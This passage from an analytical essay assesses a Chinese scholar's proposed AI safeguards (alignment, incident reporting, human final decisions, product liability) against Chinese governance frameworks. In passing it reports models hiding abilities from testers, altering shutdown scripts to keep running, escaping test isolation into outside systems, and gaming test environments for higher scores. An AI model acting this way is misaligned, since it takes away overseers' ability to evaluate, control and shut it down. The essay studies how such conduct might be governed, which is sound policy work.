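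Cao proposes that developers carry out value alignment before release, which he argues is better than patching a system after something has gone wrong. Without alignment, for example, he says an algorithm whose only goal is clicks or sales may feed people vulgar content and amplify social prejudice. He wants standard alignment requirements for data cleaning, model training and safety testing. A developer might remove prejudiced material from the data, train the model to prefer honest answers, and then test whether it gives them.

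He sees official support for this in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which added value alignment to its concepts in September 2025. The framework is non-binding guidance from TC260, the committee that drafts many of China's technical standards for AI. The next version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), also describes the main difficulty, which is that models may fail to absorb safety rules in training and some may hide their abilities from testers. Passing a required alignment test may therefore not prove much.

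Tencent Research Institute released a report on the safety and ethics of large models in early 2024, when Cao worked there. ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024) credits a Tsinghua University school, a Zhejiang University laboratory and two Tencent teams as co-authors but names no individuals, which is not enough evidence to attribute the report's proposals to Cao.

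### Reporting accidents and near misses

Of the five safeguards, incident reporting is most clearly connected to catastrophic risk. If an algorithm's decisions caused major damage, or there were signs of serious loss of control (严重失控迹象), the provider would have to report promptly and deal with the problem. Companies would share information about such incidents so that each close call becomes part of what Cao calls the whole industry's "immune memory".

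He takes the idea from workplace safety and drug monitoring. The head of a Chinese company has one hour to report a fatal workplace accident to the authorities. Drug makers also report suspected side effects before anyone has proved that the drug caused them, and regulators look for patterns across many reports. Drug monitoring is probably the better guide for loss of control, because a developer may notice worrying behaviour long before it can explain the cause.

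Cao leaves out much of what such a system would need to work, including which authority would receive the reports, how soon companies would have to send them, and what would happen to a company that didn't report. A developer that reports a loss of control invites an investigation and bad publicity, so the system needs either a penalty for staying silent or some protection for coming forward.

He calls the AI clause that lawmakers recently added to China's Cybersecurity Law an important step towards monitoring risk. The clause, in force since January 2026, mainly sets out what the state should do. *AI Safety in China #23* describes the revision as mainly a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for developers and does not directly address risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. A duty to report would therefore need further rules. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on how to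 classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents provide part of the basis for them.

Cao thinks outside regulators will struggle to keep up because algorithms change from day to day. He therefore wants companies to set up ethics committees, make a named person responsible for safety, carry out internal audits and manage risk throughout a system's life.

Large Chinese developers had already promised some of this. In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), 17 companies, including Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, agreed to name a safety leader, set up specialist teams, have experts attack their models in tests before each release or update, and tell the public about the models' limits and risks. For these companies, Cao's internal measures would mainly add the ethics committees and audits.

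In July 2025, China's AI safety association, CnAISDA, revised the companies' 2024 commitments and issued them as the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The new version added promises to cooperate internationally and to guard against misuse in frontier fields. But it is less explicit about loss of control, because it dropped the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which the companies had promised in 2024 to study in AI agents and robots.

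Both versions require emergency plans for a company's infrastructure, which the company carries out itself, but neither includes a promise to report an AI incident to a regulator. Cao's proposal would add most to existing practice here, because it would make a company tell others about a failure it might prefer to handle quietly.

### Human decisions at machine speed

Cao's fourth safeguard requires that people make the final decision on matters of life, liberty and major interests. For example, a doctor may consult an AI diagnosis but must sign the prescription. This is meant to catch errors before they do harm and to ensure that the patient can hold a person responsible.

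One objection is that human review is too slow for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and may take thousands of steps before anyone has checked the first. Cao recognizes this problem and calls the boundary between efficient automation and human control a top priority for future governance, but he doesn't say where to draw it.

One answer is for people to set an agent's limits in advance and use automatic controls to stop it if it exceeds them. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that version 2.0 of the governance framework recommends final human authority, along with "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. China's cyberspace regulator and other departments took a similar approach in their May 2026 guidelines for agents. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping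 human control* (2026), the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, while users keep the final decision.

Automatic controls can act as fast as an agent, but they only work if the agent can't disable them. In version 3.0, TC260 cites industry reports of models that were told to shut down but kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script. A circuit breaker therefore has to run where the model can't reach it, and people have to test it before they need it.

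### Making unsafe products expensive

Cao's last safeguard is product liability. He argues that AI systems are products, so their developers and providers should compensate people harmed by defects. A victim would have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

Suppose a diagnostic system misses a tumour that a reasonably safe system would have caught. If the patient had to prove fault, she might need to show that engineers made careless choices during training. Under Cao's rule, she could focus on what the system did. The company would have to pay even if it had been careful, which gives it a financial reason to find defects before they cause harm. One reason to deny AI legal personhood is that a company could otherwise try to shift the blame to a system with no money.

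Cao recognises that existing product liability law does not fit AI well. He wants to revise its definitions of product, producer and defect, and its rules on causation and on which losses it covers. But he doesn't say what the new rules should be. Proving causation could also be almost as hard as proving fault if only the company has the records.

The definition of a producer matters especially in China, where many developers publish their models' weights. If another firm removes a model's safeguards and a criminal uses the altered version, a court would have to decide whether the original model was defective and who should pay. TC260 warns that people can weaken or remove an open model's safety mechanisms, and that its developer cannot repair every copy. Cao does not discuss open-weight models in his August article.

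Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth 100 billion yuan releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 10 trillion yuan of damage, the expected damage is 10 billion yuan. But the company can lose at most 100 billion yuan, so its expected loss is only 100 million yuan, a hundredth of the expected damage. It therefore has far too little reason to spend money on preventing the disaster, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to hear the claim.

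Compulsory insurance would raise the limit on compensation, though no insurer could cover unlimited losses. Liability still encourages testing that prevents smaller harms, and some of that testing would also reveal larger dangers. Cao presents liability as one of five safeguards, so this objection doesn't defeat his whole scheme, but it does mean that preventing a catastrophe depends on the other four.

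### A model that escapes before release

His proposals can be tested against an incident in July 2026. China News Service reported that OpenAI admitted two of its models, one unreleased, had broken out of an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and entered another company's systems. Chinese developers face the same problem. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports.

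Several of Cao's safeguards barely apply to an unreleased model. Such a model has no customers who need an explanation, and it gives no advice for a doctor or judge to approve. Tiered governance doesn't help much either, because a regulator that ranks systems by use can't rank a system until someone uses it.

Product liability probably would not apply. Cao describes AI systems as products that companies have put on the market, and China's Product Quality Law has long exempted producers from liability for products they never put into circulation. The company whose systems the models entered could still sue under other rules, but it would generally have to prove fault, a burden Cao wants to spare victims.

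Value alignment does apply, since developers work on it before release. In principle, it should stop a model from breaking rules to finish a task. But developers use evaluation to find out whether alignment has worked, so they will sometimes test unsafe models. Those tests need secure isolation, close monitoring and a reliable way to stop the model. Cao asks for safety testing but does not discuss how to make the tests safe.

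His reporting rule fits the incident best. A model that breaks out of isolation shows signs of serious loss of control, and Cao's wording requires a report of such signs even if the model has caused no major damage. But he places the duty on "providers" (提供者). In Chinese AI regulation, that word usually refers to companies that offer a service, and the 2023 rules on generative AI exclude developers that do not offer their services to the public in China. A reporting law would need to name developers and cover internal testing explicitly.

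Even with that wording, the report would come after the escape, so it could help other companies close the same gap but would not have kept the models inside. Cao's earlier proposal for outside experts to test very powerful models before release might also have come too late, because developers usually run internal tests first. The internal safeguards could work sooner if the company gave its safety lead the power to refuse a dangerous test and had auditors inspect the test environment, but Cao does not specify either measure.

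TC260 quickly took up the problem in version 3.0 of its framework, which it released on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua. The new version mentions models that exploited weaknesses in a test environment to improve their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems. It treats this as a challenge to both controlling and evaluating models.

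The guidance also covers the period before release. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China's national radio website, explains that companies should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks. In the same report, an official from a technical centre under the cyberspace regulator admitted that safety guardrails still lacked regular professional testing.

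Companies do not have to follow the framework. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise AI products. The framework is more relevant to an unreleased model than most of Cao's safeguards, but it has less force than the reporting duty he wants.

### Thresholds and a duty to stop

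Under the safeguards Cao proposed in August, a company that found its model could help a novice make a pathogen would have to improve the model's alignment and manage its risks carefully in-house. He did not ask for capability thresholds or a duty to halt development.

The official framework already gives more weight to capability than Cao did in August. Under version 2.0, regulators would grade risk by a system's level of intelligence, how people use it and how widely they use it. Version 3.0 keeps these factors. Sheehan and Singer report that, ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 began recruiting organisations to draft a formal grading standard. They also expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States.

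Chinese companies' promises have been weaker on red lines. Singer (2025) notes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines for severe risks, whereas the 2024 Chinese commitments contain more about data and infrastructure security. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted AI to support economic growth. That could also explain Cao's silence on them, though he gives no reason for it.

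Thresholds would not necessarily be hard to fit into Chinese practice. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, starts from China's four-phase emergency system of prevention, warning, response and recovery. Chinese authorities are extending this system to advanced AI, but concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning are still under development. The paper argues that frontier safety frameworks could supply these mechanisms, since the frameworks' tests and planned safeguards come before deployment.

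Cao's reporting system would belong partly to the warning phase, when a company sees signs of lost control, and partly to the response phase, after damage has occurred. Capability tests would add a warning before anything had gone wrong. Procedurally, the measures fit these phases convincingly, but a test result doesn't oblige a company to stop unless someone has made that a requirement. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 showed how easily a company can narrow a duty it imposed on itself.

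Shanghai AI Laboratory has attached consequences to the results of its tests. Its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, developed with Concordia AI, uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable danger. In a technical report from July 2025, the laboratory's researchers examined models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. A model below the yellow line is suitable for routine release with monitoring, while one between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, its development, deployment or both must be suspended.

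The researchers found that no model had crossed a red line. That result is too old to be reassuring about current models, and the laboratory updated its analysis in February 2026. But the framework shows that a Chinese institution can combine capability thresholds with a rule for halting. Cao's August proposals lack that combination, and his earlier call for rigorous checks on highly capable models would be a natural place to add it.

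More recent Chinese testing makes the question more urgent. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that the indices on its risk-monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. In September it noted a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Developers can evidently delay or limit access, but Cao's August proposals would not require them to.

A national AI law could create that obligation. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. By October, Chinese experts had produced draft laws of their own.
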